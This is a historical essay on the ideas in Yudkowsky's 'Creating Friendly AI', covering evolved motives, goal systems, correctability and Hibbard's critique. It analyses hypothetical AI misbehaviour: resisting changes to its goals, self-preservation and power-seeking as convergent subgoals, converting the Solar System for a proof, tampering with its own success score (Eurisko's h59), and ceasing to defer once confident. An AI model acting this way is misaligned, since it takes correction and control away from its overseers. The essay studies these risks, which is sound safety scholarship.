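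The remedies were much less advanced. Burden (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, calls most thinking on the subject before the turn of the millennium "extremely speculative". This is too harsh on Weld and Etzioni, who had a working method for a small problem, and on Wiener, who argued from a program that existed. It is fair to the rest, because advising programmers to give a machine good motives doesn't explain how to program them.

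None of these writers had dealt with the problem that trapped Williamson's inventor. Making a machine's goal unchangeable makes the programmers' first mistake permanent, but if the goal can be changed, somebody may change it for the worse, or the machine may do so by accident while rewriting itself. A safe design would have to let the machine accept corrections to its goal and reject corruptions, which would require some way to tell them apart.

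## Evolutionary psychology and the case against human-like machine motives

Yudkowsky thought that many of the people who argued with him on mailing lists were worrying about the wrong things. They expected real machines to resent taking orders, as Asimov's Susan Calvin expected of robots. CFAI devotes about thirty pages to this expectation before it gets to the design, drawing its argument from evolutionary psychology, which explains human desires by the problems our ancestors faced.

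In December 1998, Yudkowsky used evolution to argue against human goals, which he called genetic puppet strings. He took this as a reason to let a superintelligence find better goals. In CFAI, he instead used evolution to predict which motives a machine would lack.

### What Tooby and Cosmides argued

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Psychology* traces the modern field to the late 1980s and early 1990s, when the psychologist Leda Cosmides and the anthropologist John Tooby joined Donald Symons at the University of California. Cosmides and Tooby edited *The Adapted Mind* with the anthropologist Jerome Barkow. In the book's introduction, *Evolutionary Psychology and Conceptual Integration*, Cosmides, Tooby and Barkow (1992) say they wanted to bring the field to a wider scientific audience.

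In *The Psychological Foundations of Culture*, the chapter that mattered to Yudkowsky, Tooby and Cosmides (1992) attack the view that the mind starts out nearly blank and society fills it in. They argue that the mind contains many specialised mechanisms, which natural selection built to solve problems such as choosing a mate or getting others to cooperate. Their example is the eye. Chance can spread a single useless mutation through a species, but it is extremely unlikely to assemble a lens, an iris, a retina and the brain circuits that interpret the image. They conclude that "complex functional organization is the signature of selection".

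Engineers build machines for all sorts of purposes, but selection builds organisms for only one, which is to spread their own design. That is why wild horses aren't born with saddle-shaped humps. But organisms don't usually pursue that purpose. Tooby and Cosmides call them "adaptation-executers" rather than "fitness-maximizers". A liking for salt helped our ancestors reproduce, but a woman who salts her eggs does so because she likes salt, not because she is trying to have more descendants.

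Yudkowsky illustrates the difference between having a goal and having inherited reflexes with an imaginary adding machine whose ancestors did well whenever they reached the number 67. The machine has inherited separate reflexes for different numbers, so it adds 5 to 62 and 4 to 63. Given 61, it adds 8 and gets 69. This is hard to explain if its goal is 67, but easy to explain if it has only a set of reflexes and no good one for 61.

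The chapter clearly influenced Yudkowsky. He writes in CFAI's glossary that he did not understand evolution until he read it. He also quotes the phrase about adaptation-executers with one verb changed, which suggests he was quoting from memory.

### From evolved minds to built ones

Set out as steps, Yudkowsky's argument runs:

1. Motives such as vengefulness and the love of status are complex adaptations, with many parts that have to work together.
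2. Such a thing appears only if some process builds it.
3. In humans the process was natural selection, acting mainly on individuals who competed with one another.
4. A programmed AI has no such history, and its programmers have no reason to write these motives in.
5. So it won't have them, any more than a pizza will grow on a palm tree.
6. It may still find that a particular act, such as hitting back, serves its goals. But then it will do so only when the act serves them.

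The genetics behind step 2 also explains why people find the conclusion so strange. Suppose a motive needs five genes, and one person in ten carries each. Only one person in 100,000 would have the full set, which is too few for selection to work on. Each gene must become common before selection can favor the next, so everyone ends up with the same basic machinery. Because nobody has met an intelligent being without this machinery, people can easily mistake it for a part of intelligence.

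For step 3, Yudkowsky cites *The Red Queen*, by the science writer Matt Ridley, on competition within a species. The best genes of one generation spread until they are only average, so the competition never ends. He thought this could explain both the peacock's tail and human intelligence.

The most important case is selfishness. Yudkowsky argues that putting oneself at the centre of one's goals is an added feature, which a mind can lack without having had anything removed. An AI without this feature would value its own code only as a tool, as he valued his computer. He considers the objection that any mind able to think about itself will come to value itself. He answers that if self-reflection were the cause, the mind would value its goal system, the part doing the valuing. Humans, he argues, value the whole person because the whole person is what reproduces.

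Yudkowsky treats the lust for power in the same way. He contrasts Rockefeller's money, which Rockefeller could have spent on anything, with Gandhi's influence, which depended on his staying peaceful. People who claim to serve a cause tend to collect the kind of power Rockefeller had. Yudkowsky calls this tendency a strictly evolved bias and writes of a Friendly AI that "No temptation would exist."

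### Punching an AI in the nose

A human who gets punched clenches his fists before he has time to think. Yudkowsky imagines a very young AI that, when punched, only decides not to stand in the same place next time. A slightly older AI knows that people usually have reasons for what they do, so it asks whether the punch was necessary and whether it should punch itself every so often. When it learns that the attacker wanted to hurt it, it asks him to stop wanting that.

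Hitting back is much harder for an AI to think of. It would have to see that it and the attacker are opponents, like two chess players, and that people attack less when they expect a blow in return. Even the fact that it is a target may not be obvious to the AI. Yudkowsky describes a traffic-control AI that needs 512 gigabytes of memory, and a saboteur who removes one gigabyte. The AI can tell that its traffic forecasts will get worse, but it has no particular reason to conclude that somebody hates it.

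People often told Yudkowsky that a clever AI would discover that retaliation works and then turn it into an instinct, because instincts are faster. He replied that human neurons fire about 200 times a second, so the brain has to prepare its reactions in advance, whereas a processor running at two billion steps a second can almost instantly reconsider the reasons for retaliating. He argued that an instinct would save perhaps 1 per cent of the time and make the AI retaliate even when this damaged its goals, so an AI that cared about those goals would not adopt one.

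This is a good answer if the AI designs its own reflexes, but it doesn't cover habits that someone else trains into it. Today's neural networks do much of their work in parallel, as the brain does, and they pick up automatic responses in training without choosing them.

### Honest mistakes about oneself

To explain self-serving belief, Yudkowsky imagines four equally able people who want to be chief of a tribe:

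| Candidate | Real motive | What the candidate tells the tribe |
|---|---|---|
| First | The perks | Wants the perks |
| Second | The good of the tribe | Will do as well as anyone else |
| Third | The good of the tribe | Will do far better than the others (believes it, wrongly) |
| Fourth | The perks | Will do better than the others (a lie) |

People have no reason to back someone who is openly selfish, and someone who judges their own abilities accurately has nothing special to promise. A liar risks being caught, because people have evolved to notice lies. Someone who sincerely overrates themselves can make splendid promises without lying, so selection favours such people. An AI has no such evolutionary history. Yudkowsky thought an AI was as likely to slant its beliefs in favour of a tadpole in some puddle as in its own favour, though he admitted that a malfunction would more often affect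 something inside the AI than a tadpole.

Yudkowsky credits nobody for this explanation, but the biologist Robert Trivers had already suggested in 1976, in the foreword to Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene*, that animals might deceive themselves in order to deceive others better.

According to Yudkowsky, breeding this bias into AIs would require giving them rivals, chances to lie, and something like a face that reveals what they believe. He thought nobody would do this by accident. But a company that keeps whichever version of its AI inspires the most confidence in customers applies some of the same selection pressure. Since an AI has no face to reveal its beliefs, it might overstate things without needing to deceive itself.

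CFAI makes less use of Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's research. In one of their experiments, people imagined being $300 richer and chose between a sure gain of $100 and an even chance of gaining $200 or nothing. Others imagined being $500 richer and chose between a sure loss of $100 and an even chance of losing $200 or nothing. Both groups were choosing between ending up with $400 for certain and an even chance of $300 or $500, yet most people in the first group took the sure option and most in the second gambled.

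Yudkowsky used this experiment to explain why people need firm rules, such as leaving early for the airport or never eating "just one" cookie. Our judgement shifts with the wording of a question and with how close the cookie is, so we decide beforehand and refuse to reconsider. He thought an AI would need such rules only to save computing time or to make up for inexperience. He took the experiment from an encyclopedia of cognitive science, so he may not have read the original paper.

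### What the argument leaves open

Step 4 is the weakest. Selection can build human-like motives, but other processes could too, and machines might also go through selection. Tooby and Cosmides remark that Darwin's logic would apply equally to robots that reproduced themselves, and Hanson had told Yudkowsky in 1998 that AIs would evolve. Yudkowsky replies in CFAI that a breeder would score AIs on tests, which would probably produce an AI that wants to solve tests. That may be true in one laboratory, but it is less convincing for thousands of AIs that compete for customers and computers, where the ones that look after themselves might well spread.

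Imitation is a bigger problem for the argument. Language models learn from what people have written, and people write about revenge, ambition and the fear of death. A model can therefore produce a convincing threat even though it didn't evolve. Whether it wants revenge in the human sense is debatable, but if it acts on the threat, the harm may be the same. Yudkowsky noticed this possibility in a footnote, where he says that a fairly stupid AI might find "punch back" in its memories of human literature, or might instead try to strangle the attacker or burst into tears. He didn't pursue the idea because he expected programmers to design most of the mind themselves.

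Critics have accused evolutionary psychology of telling untestable stories, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists this among the main objections to the field. The argument about AI can hold even if any particular story is wrong. But if more of human motivation comes from culture than Tooby and Cosmides believed, a machine that learns from culture could acquire more of that motivation too.

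Even where the argument against human-like motives works, it rules out evolved kindness as well as malice. Ridley's *The Origins of Virtue*, on CFAI's reading list, explains how selection produced people who help one another. Many people hoped that AIs would treat us well if we treated them well. Yudkowsky answered that any intelligent AI has reason to get along with people who can help or hurt it, even one that wants to build a 200-foot cheesecake or exterminate humanity. Humans evolved a loyalty that outlasts its usefulness. An AI without it would have no reason to keep cooperating once it no longer needed us, unless its programmers had given it one.

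An AI may also seek power without wanting it for its own sake. Yudkowsky had told den Otter in 1999 that survival could be merely a means to other goals, and CFAI generalizes this to "convergent subgoals", which are useful for almost any final goal. A typical AI would want the future to contain something capable that shares its goals, and the simplest way to arrange that is to survive and become more capable itself. There are exceptions, such as an AI that wants to shut itself down.

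He also lists turning all the matter in the solar system into computers, human bodies included. An AI that wants only to solve a mathematical problem will convert the Earth even if this raises its chance of success only from 99.9 per cent with existing computers to 99.99 per cent. Yudkowsky's own example was the Riemann hypothesis story, and in CFAI's glossary he recalls first hearing a version of it from Minsky.

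Yudkowsky saw the problem clearly in 2001. He denied that it was a "killer problem" for Friendly AI, because a subgoal cannot override the final goal it serves. This is correct if the final goal is right, but if the goal leaves something out, the same reasoning makes the mistake much more dangerous. He accepted this too, and called it the main reason to make sure that the first superintelligence is Friendly. But the passage takes up only about three pages, forty pages after the long argument that AIs won't be selfish or power-hungry, and a hasty reader could come away reassured.

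In "The Basic AI Drives" (2008), the AI researcher Steve Omohundro used the economic theory of rational choice to argue that advanced AIs of almost any design will try to improve themselves, protect themselves, acquire resources and keep their goals from changing, unless someone takes care to prevent it. His example was a chess-playing robot, which would resist being switched off because it can't win games while it is off. Most of these drives are already in CFAI, but Yudkowsky had discussed them mainly as what would follow if Friendliness failed, while Omohundro presented them as what to expect by default.

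### Earlier uses of the argument

Vinge's remark in 1993 about creatures "based on fang and talon" only hinted at the idea. The psychologist Steven Pinker went much further in *How the Mind Works* (1997), a popular book that relies heavily on Tooby and Cosmides. Discussing Asimov's laws, Pinker asks why anyone would need to forbid a robot to do harm, as if malevolence came with intelligence. He points out that self-preservation doesn't emerge by itself in a complex system and that somebody has to program it in. These points are steps 4 and 5 of Yudkowsky's argument, and Pinker published them four years before CFAI.

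CFAI doesn't cite Pinker's book. Yudkowsky could have read it, or he could have drawn the same conclusion as Pinker from the same chapter, which contrasts evolved machines with engineered ones. Either way, he wasn't the first to apply evolutionary psychology to the motives of machines. He took the theory from Tooby and Cosmides and adapted it to AI at far greater length than Pinker had. No earlier writer is known to have worked through what an AI would have to learn before it thought of retaliating, or to have asked whether a habit of retaliating would benefit the AI.

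## The goal system in Creating Friendly AI

If a machine has only the motives its makers give it, they need to choose the right ones. Yudkowsky expected programmers to make mistakes, and most of the design in CFAI is about how an AI could recover from those mistakes. Like the inventor in Williamson's story, the programmers needed a goal that the machine would let them correct but would protect from accidental damage.

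### Supergoals, subgoals and desirability

A supergoal is a goal that a system pursues for its own sake, while a subgoal is one it pursues only as a means. In Yudkowsky's design, the AI has one supergoal, Friendliness, and does everything else, including improving itself, because it predicts that doing so will lead to Friendliness.

Yudkowsky calls an event's tendency to lead to the supergoal its "desirability". The AI works backwards from the supergoal, assigning desirability to the events it predicts will lead there. In one of his examples, a data-mining program works efficiently in order to fulfil users' requests, and fulfils requests in order to be Friendly. Suppose Friendliness is worth 100 units and a fulfilled request has a 98 per cent chance of being Friendly. Fulfilling the request is then worth 98, and a faster search with a 50 per cent chance of getting it done is worth 49. If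 the user turns out to be Saddam Hussein, the AI no longer predicts that fulfilling his request will be Friendly, so the request and everything that served it lose their desirability. Fulfilling requests was only a means to Friendliness, so the AI has no remaining desire to help him that it must overcome.

Passing values along one link at a time can go wrong. Speed usually helps with requests, and fulfilled requests are usually Friendly, but a program could also gain speed by deleting the user's files. Yudkowsky therefore treated subgoals as shortcuts, which the AI should check against the supergoal before doing anything important. The ideal calculation has no subgoals in it:

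desirability of an action = sum over all outcomes of (probability of the outcome × value of the outcome)

The goal system uses the rule of maximising expected utility, which von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern formalised in 1944. Yudkowsky doesn't mention them. The predecessor he names is SHRDLU, Terry Winograd's program that planned how to move toy blocks by dividing a goal into subgoals. Yudkowsky inherited this part of the design, and didn't think the expected utility formula explained much about intelligence. He wanted the AI to use the formula as a standard for judging its own shortcuts.

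Yudkowsky also had a strict rule that programmers should never give the AI a supergoal that they want only as a means to something else. For example, they might want a young AI to improve itself instead of spending all its time helping whoever is in the room. The quick way to get this is to make self-improvement a second supergoal that outranks Friendliness. Yudkowsky wanted them to ask why they cared about self-improvement and to give the AI that reason instead, which is that a more capable Friendly AI could help more people.

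A young AI couldn't work out such reasons alone, so its programmers would type them in. The AI would treat their statements as evidence and weigh them using Bayes's theorem. Suppose it gives "curiosity leads to discoveries" a 10 per cent chance of being true. It expects the programmers to say so nine times in ten if it is true, and once in 10,000 times if it is false. When it reads the sentence, its confidence rises to 99.9 per cent, mainly because it thinks the programmers would so rarely say this if it were false.

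In an AI, the same theorem could do much of what pain and frustration do for people. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that wants to make a loud noise and has a camera, a microphone and a monitor. During a thunderstorm it notices that noise follows flashes of light, so it flashes its monitor. It is 80 per cent confident that flashes cause noise, and if they do, it expects them to work 95 per cent of the time. Its confidence drops to 17 per cent after one silent flash and to 1 per cent after a second. It then gives up because the likely benefit of another flash no longer outweighs the drawbacks. The AI can persist far longer if it expects success to be rare. If the programmers tell it that curiosity pays off about once in a thousand tries, and it is 98 per cent sure that they are right, it will still be 90 per cent sure after 1,694 consecutive failures.

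Yudkowsky searched for earlier work on applying Bayesian inference to failed actions and found none, though he suspected that somebody had already thought of it. The statistician William Thompson had done so in 1933, when he worked out how to choose between two medical treatments while learning from each result. Yudkowsky took Bayesian inference from existing work and rediscovered this application of it.

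### Programmers' statements as evidence

An AI that is certain of its supergoals has a reason to resist anyone who tries to change them. If it has three supergoals and a programmer wants to delete one, it predicts that all three will be fulfilled if it keeps them, but only two if one is deleted. It will therefore stop the programmer if it can.

Yudkowsky's solution was to make the AI uncertain about its own supergoal. It would regard Friendliness as something outside itself that it knows only imperfectly, and its current description of Friendliness as a hypothesis. It would regard the programmers as people who know more about the subject. He called this external reference semantics, and worked through an example in which the AI is 90 per cent sure that some act is Friendly. Out of 100,000 possible worlds, it expects the following:

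| What the programmer types | Worlds where the act is Friendly | Worlds where it is not | Chance that it is Friendly |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Friendly" | 72,000 | 100 | 99.86% |
| "Unfriendly" | 9 | 9,000 | 0.1% |
| Nothing | 17,991 | 900 | 95.24% |

One word from the programmer is enough to reverse the AI's opinion, but the AI isn't trying to make the programmer type "Friendly". It treats the word as evidence of Friendliness, just as a thermometer reading is evidence of warmth. Getting the programmer to type the word would not make anything Friendlier, just as heating the thermometer would not warm the room.

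The uncertainty gives the AI a reason to accept corrections. If it is 90 per cent sure that a plan fits its description of Friendliness, and 90 per cent sure of the description, the plan has only an 81 per cent chance of being Friendly, which more information could improve. Yudkowsky illustrates this with comic dialogues in which a programmer tells an AI to love its mommy and daddy. The AI starts turning the universe into copies of him. When he changes its goal to satisfying him, it decides to rewire his brain for maximum satisfaction. A better version accepts his correction but has already converted the Midwest. The last version wonders for a few seconds whether it has misunderstood, then asks him.

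An AI like this defers to its programmers only while it thinks they know better. If it believes their correction has a 95 per cent chance of being right and its own view a 60 per cent chance, it accepts the correction. If it later becomes 99 per cent sure of its own view, it no longer has that reason to defer. That is desirable if the AI is right, but it may have misunderstood from the start what the programmers' words are evidence of, and it could then become very confident about the wrong thing.

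The programmers can't solve this by telling the AI to trust them, because that instruction is only another typed sentence. Yudkowsky saw the circularity and concluded that the programmers must never lie or exaggerate. If they say they are 99 per cent certain but are right 95 per cent of the time, a sensible AI will read "99" as "95". If it catches them lying about something basic, it may stop believing anything they have told it.

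He sums up the idea with "The map is not the territory", a slogan from Alfred Korzybski's writing on language in the 1930s. The philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam had argued in the 1970s that a word such as "water" refers to the substance itself, whatever people believe about it. In AI, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published a method in 2000 for inferring an expert's goal from the expert's behaviour. Nothing shows that Yudkowsky knew this work. Bostrom had suggested to him in February 1999 that an AI should be able to revise the values its programmers gave it, but didn't explain how. Using uncertainty about the supergoal to make an AI accept correction was apparently new.

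### Shapers and anchors

The AI would eventually ask how the programmers know what is Friendly. Yudkowsky approaches this question with the example of a traffic-control AI whose programmers tell it, one vehicle at a time, to get each vehicle to its destination at 40 miles per hour. A falling refrigerator then kills the programmers before they say anything about vehicle 4,145. If the AI thinks their thousands of statements had a common cause, it will guess 40 miles per hour for that vehicle too.

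A "shaper" is anything that produces or changes a moral belief. It may be a principle such as equality, or a habit of mind such as wanting a reason before treating people differently. Suppose someone proposes that the wishes of people whose surnames begin with P should count half as much as everyone else's. Most listeners will see no reason for it. If the proposer says that these people are responsible for 90 per cent of all mime performances, listeners can check the figure and ask why it matters. An AI that has learned these shapers can reject the proposal even if nobody has discussed surnames with it. When a programmer's judgement comes from a good principle and a factual mistake, the AI can also keep the principle, correct the mistake and reach a better judgement.

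An "anchor" marks a belief whose reasons nobody fully knows. A programmer may feel strongly that something is wrong but give a bad argument against it. An AI without an anchor would refute the argument and drop the belief. The anchor makes the AI keep the belief for now and look for the reason the programmer couldn't put into words. Yudkowsky warned that the AI must look for what was actually in the programmer's mind, and not accept just any argument that supports the belief.

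The AI can also approve or condemn one shaper on the basis of another, and it uses its whole philosophy to judge the parts. This is close to what John Rawls called reflective equilibrium in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), where a person adjusts principles and particular judgements until they fit together. Yudkowsky may have arrived at the idea independently. Anchors have no known predecessor.

Two AIs with different programmers might end up with different philosophies. To prevent this, Yudkowsky divided the human mind into three layers: what nearly all people share, abilities and emotional strengths that vary along a bell curve, and individual beliefs and memories. He thought a Friendly AI should base its philosophy on the first two layers and leave out whatever is peculiar to its programmers. If it superimposed everyone's preferences, he argued, selfishness would cancel out because each person's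 selfishness favours a different person, while altruism would add up like the light in a laser.

This is clever, but people's altruistic aims differ too. Most people care far more about their own children and country than about strangers. Some unpleasant traits, such as enjoying the punishment of outsiders, may also be common enough to add up.

### Judging its own code

Under causal validity semantics, the AI regards itself as the result of its makers' plan and checks whether each part of itself came about in a way they would approve of. Bugs, bits of memory flipped by radiation, and prejudices a programmer is secretly ashamed of all fail this test. Similarly, someone who means to type "friendly" and sees "frqendly" will delete the *q* because it wasn't part of the plan.

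The AI's code has no special authority over it. Yudkowsky writes that programming a craving for ice cream into the AI would work no better than typing an instruction to crave ice cream. Either way, the AI learns only that somebody thought it should have one. He hoped this would let the AI repair mistakes in his theory. If a later researcher wrote a better book called *Creating Friendlier AI*, the AI should redesign itself to match.

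The difficulty is that the test relies on the rule that an effect can't be more valid than its cause. Before there was life on Earth, nothing was valid, so by this rule nothing ever could be. Yudkowsky says he spent a year or two relying on the mere possibility of an objective morality before he found another way out. In CFAI he argued that a rule which invalidates everything also invalidates itself, and that the AI could instead rely on the judgement of its philosophy as a whole. He called this "renormalization", and admitted he was still slightly shaky on this part.

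An AI that examines its own philosophy can catch a mistake only if the rest of that philosophy is sound enough to reveal it. An AI that starts out believing that only its owners matter might examine itself carefully and find nothing wrong. Yudkowsky knew that the AI needed a good "seed" to start from, and he hoped that many different seeds would lead to the same result, but he gives no proof that they would. The idea of an AI that treats its own code as evidence of what its makers meant was apparently new, and it is the least finished part of the design.

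### Rules against its own mistakes

An ethical injunction is a rule to which the AI makes no exceptions, because it is more likely to break the rule by mistake than for a good reason. Yudkowsky's main example is a rule against hiding anything from the programmers. Suppose a thousand young AIs each conclude that they ought to hide something. In 990 cases something has gone wrong with the AI, and in the other ten the programmers are about to make a terrible mistake. All thousand AIs may have reasoned in the same way and feel equally sure, so a young AI that reaches this conclusion should take that as a sign that it is malfunctioning.

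He took the idea from human morality. People say that the end doesn't justify the means because, historically, those who thought it did were usually wrong. The philosopher R. M. Hare had defended firm moral rules on similar grounds in *Moral Thinking* (1981), arguing that only an "archangel" with perfect knowledge and no bias could safely do without them. Nothing connects Yudkowsky with Hare's book, but he did adapt an old defence of strict rules by applying Bayes's theorem to an AI's own thoughts.

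Deciding when the AI may stop obeying is harder, because an AI that decides it has outgrown the rule may be exactly the one that needs it. Yudkowsky thought it was probably safe to let the rule lapse once the AI had superhuman intelligence and a wide margin for error, because an AI lacks the human tendency to overrate itself. He also accepted that an AI whose goals had already failed wouldn't care about the rule. The rule is mainly useful earlier, while the AI is still Friendly and can help the programmers build a device that records its thoughts where no later version can alter them, much as Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast before he heard the Sirens. Yudkowsky called the cheap version of this device a "poor man's flight recorder".

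The AI would cooperate because of what Yudkowsky called unity of will. If John Doe tells Sally Smith that his philosophy is to look out for John Doe, she takes it to mean that she should look out for Sally Smith. An AI without self-centred goals wouldn't make this substitution. It would judge its own reliability as it would judge any other new, untested program's, and would agree with its programmers that such a program needs safeguards. If they deleted a fast sorting routine from its code, the AI would write another because it has a use for one. Yudkowsky wanted it to rebuild deleted safeguards for the same reason.

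Yudkowsky found the spirit of this in other people's books. When he contrasted an AI's own friendliness with Asimov's laws, he had in mind *The Tao Is Silent* (1977), in which Smullyan preferred natural goodness to goodness that people force on themselves out of duty. He also quotes at length from Terry Pratchett's novel *Feet of Clay* (1996), about a golem who obeys the words in his head until they are gone and then has to decide for himself. He took his motto for the AI from the novel: "Not Thou Shalt Not. I Will Not." He adapted an attitude from both books, but neither contains anything like the mechanism of unity of will, which was apparently new.

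### The Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe

A "subgoal stomp" happens when an AI pursues a subgoal so hard that it defeats the goal it was meant to serve. Yudkowsky's example is an AI that turns the Solar System into computers to solve the Riemann Hypothesis.

In their textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig credit Minsky with the example of a machine that takes over the Earth's resources to build supercomputers. Yudkowsky also recalled hearing a version from Minsky, so the credit doesn't depend on the textbook alone. He adopted the example and added an account of how the accident could happen.

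One way this could happen is that the AI does not look far enough ahead. Suppose a proof is worth 10 units of Friendliness to the person who asked for it. Killing six billion people would do vastly more harm than that, so an AI that weighed both would not take the planets apart to find the proof. The danger is that it never calculates the harm. Yudkowsky proposed a warning sign that is quick to compute, such as the number of grams of matter an action would affect. If the number was high, the AI would stop and work out the consequences properly. He also argued that an AI able to take the Solar System apart would be clever enough to notice the people in it, and that programmers would see hundreds of harmless blunders of this kind before a fatal one.

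The other way is for the programmers to make the proof a supergoal. A person who asks for a proof wants somebody to read it and wouldn't kill to get it, but an AI given only the instruction has none of this context. Converting the Solar System is then not a mistake by the AI's own standards, because nothing in its goals counts against it, and greater intelligence only makes the AI better at doing it. Yudkowsky thought that building such a machine would take "sheer gibbering stupidity", but this was too optimistic, because clever people often turn a means into an end in just this way. A company does so when it trains a program to maximise something it can measure, such as clicks or test scores.

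### Wireheading

In wireheading, a system interferes with whatever measures success instead of fulfilling its goal. Lenat's Eurisko did this in the early 1980s. One of the first heuristics it invented, h59, quickly rose to nearly the highest possible rating of 999. Lenat's group was excited but couldn't see what made the rule so good. They then found that whenever Eurisko made a valuable new conjecture, h59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. Because the rules had access to all of Eurisko's code, they could have got round any ordinary safeguard, so Lenat put a small part of the program where they couldn't change it. Another heuristic was that Eurisko should delete every heuristic a machine had invented. Luckily, that heuristic was one of the first Eurisko deleted.

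Yudkowsky quotes Lenat's account in full and says that the problem and its solution arguably marked the beginning of Friendly AI as a field. He accepts Lenat's fix for a young AI, which he thinks should not change its goal system until it can predict the results. But he doesn't think protected code would hold back an AI that could rewrite anything.

His long-term answer is for the AI to judge the future by its current goals. In Yudkowsky's words, an AI that foresees its own wireheading thinks "Uh oh" and not "Oh boy!" For example, an AI whose goal is to cure patients might keep a count of its cures. It could cure a hundred people, or cure nobody and change the count to a million. Changing the count would make it believe it had done wonderfully, but it has to choose beforehand, and by its current goal a hundred cures are better than none.

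This works if the goal refers to actual patients. If the AI's goal is whatever its concept of success contains, it can fulfil the goal by changing the concept. Yudkowsky pointed this out and meant external reference semantics to prevent it. He adapted the problem from Lenat, and his solution goes well beyond Lenat's. But it assumes that programmers can choose what the goal refers to. When they train an AI with rewards, they may not know whether it has learned to want cures or a high count.

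In 2001 Yudkowsky mocked people who imagined an AI "gobbling whole solar systems" to store an ever larger pleasure score. In 2004 he gave almost the same scenario as a serious example of how an AI design could fail.

### Hibbard's critique

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, published the most detailed early criticism of the design in May 2003. His political argument was that the ideas might come from idealistic researchers with $5,000 computers, but the dangerous AIs would run on computers costing $5 billion, which only corporations and governments could afford. He expected these owners to give their AIs their own values, meaning profit or military and political power. If researchers objected, a government could take over their work and forbid them to publish, as had happened with cryptography in the 1970s. Hibbard thought only a public movement and an agency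 with powers of inspection could force the owners to protect everyone's interests.

He was right about the computers. CFAI is full of advice for conscientious programmers and has much less to say about their employers.

Hibbard also made three technical objections. He argued that the institute's guidelines used words such as "valid", "good" and "mistaken" without defining them rigorously, so an owner could interpret them as he liked. He also objected that the definition of Friendliness required the AI to separate the layers of most human minds, which only a superintelligence could do, and that until it became one, the AI would learn from whatever values its programmers had chosen. Finally, he argued that Bayesian reasoning wasn't a sufficient model of intelligence, which also needs sensory experience and learning from rewards.

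The last of these criticisms is mostly mistaken. Yudkowsky used Bayes's theorem to describe how an AI should weigh evidence, and his separate theory of intelligence gave the senses a substantial role. The other two criticisms are serious. He could reply that a Friendly AI is supposed to start with rough definitions and improve them. But the improvement depends on the starting point, and a company that wanted an AI loyal to its shareholders could choose a different one.

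The institute replied, and the argument continued on its mailing lists. One defender said that the guidelines were about minds that derive their own values. Hibbard answered that values can be derived only from other values. Yudkowsky had already conceded this in CFAI, writing that nobody knows of a morality "that can be explained to a rock", and that if someone deleted the AI's whole philosophy, the AI might not recover it. The concession helps Hibbard's political case, because if values must come from other values, it matters a great deal who supplies the first ones. Ben Goertzel, another AI developer, thought that much of the dispute depended on how quickly the Singularity would happen. At the institute's request, Hibbard drafted a regulation that a government could enforce. He came to think that his opponents despised the democratic process, and compared them to the Marxists he had argued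 with in the 1960s and 1970s.

### Coherent Extrapolated Volition

A year later, Yudkowsky (2004) replaced his definition of Friendliness in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. He expected the essay to be out of date by late June, and later added that it was out of date after two days.

In the essay's opening example, a man called Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would carry out his decision but not his "volition", Yudkowsky's term for what Fred would choose if he knew where the diamond was. Yudkowsky argues that the AI should do for humanity what a sensible friend would do for Fred. It should work out what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together, and act where those wishes agree.

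Agreement depends on how strong and settled people's wishes are, as well as how many people share them, so a strong and settled wish of 10 per cent of humanity might block a weak and confused preference of 60 per cent. The AI should also need much less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. If there were an 80 per cent chance that our distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand, that would be a poor reason to make everyone eat it today, but a good reason to stop people from destroying the cheesecakes we have.

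Yudkowsky kept much of the 2001 design. The AI still looks for what people mean behind what they say, and corrects their factual mistakes. It still judges and rewrites its own procedure by renormalization. If a young AI finds people's wishes too confused to predict, it still calls a programmer, suspends itself or shuts down rather than guessing.

Yudkowsky dropped his plan to build a philosophy from what all human minds have in common. The new procedure starts with each person's own wishes, including the individual beliefs that the old definition left out, and looks for agreement only after improving them. He also stopped trying to say what a Friendly AI would do. His short answer in CFAI had been "the elimination of involuntary pain, death, coercion, and stupidity", but under the new procedure, humanity's improved wishes would decide this instead.

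The larger change was in how much error he thought a design could survive. In 2001 he believed that an AI with the right core could correct any number of surface mistakes, and he listed preserving the current supergoals as something an AI should avoid. In 2004 he wanted a precisely specified "invariant", something that stays the same however often the AI rewrites itself. The two positions are compatible if the invariant is the procedure for finding out what people want rather than its latest result. But by 2004 he thought the hardest part of the problem was designing a framework for an invariant that didn't automatically kill everyone.

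Yudkowsky gave two examples of how an AI's goals could go wrong. An AI built around a reward button, which people press when they are pleased, might fill the Solar System with ever larger records of its total reward. An AI trained to make people smile might fill it with tiny smiling faces. The second example looks like a reply to Hibbard, who had proposed training machines to recognise human happiness in faces and voices and to value it above everything else.

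## How later writers divide the credit

The fullest history of these ideas came from Yudkowsky's own institute. Luke Muehlhauser, then the Singularity Institute's executive director, compiled LessWrong's timeline of early ideas in March 2012 under the username lukeprog. He had already posted a companion history in prose. Academic surveys, histories of the Singularity and attacks on transhumanism have since divided the credit in other ways.

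### Muehlhauser's two histories

Muehlhauser introduced the timeline by saying that the ideas had changed over decades as they "passed from mind to mind", rather than appearing all at once in "a Few Great Men". A typical entry has a date, a label for the idea and a quotation. This can show who came first, but not that one writer got an idea from another. When Wei Dai asked whether the work had been worth the time, Muehlhauser replied that it could reduce hero worship and help people estimate how often people reach such conclusions independently. To estimate that, he would have needed to find out which of these writers had read the others.

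His labels can also mislead. He files the 1977 novel *The Adolescence of P1* under "the treacherous turn", a term from a book by Bostrom that hadn't yet come out. The novel does contain something like it, but the label makes the story look closer to later theory than it was.

The timeline also stops in 1993, three years before Yudkowsky's first essay. Muehlhauser wrote that many important new ideas then came from the Extropians list, but he believed its posts from before 1998 were private. Wei Dai found posts from 1996 and 1997 in the list's archive, and Muehlhauser admitted he had probably got the year wrong. Those two years include Yudkowsky's earliest arguments with other members.

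One reader accused Muehlhauser of cherry-picking because he had left out everyone who doubted the danger. Muehlhauser asked who had criticised the idea before 1993, and the reader answered that nobody bothers to criticise an idea until it becomes popular. That is a reasonable defence of the gap before 1993, but a history of the following years would need to include the critics, since Max More's objection prompted *Coding a Transhuman AI*.

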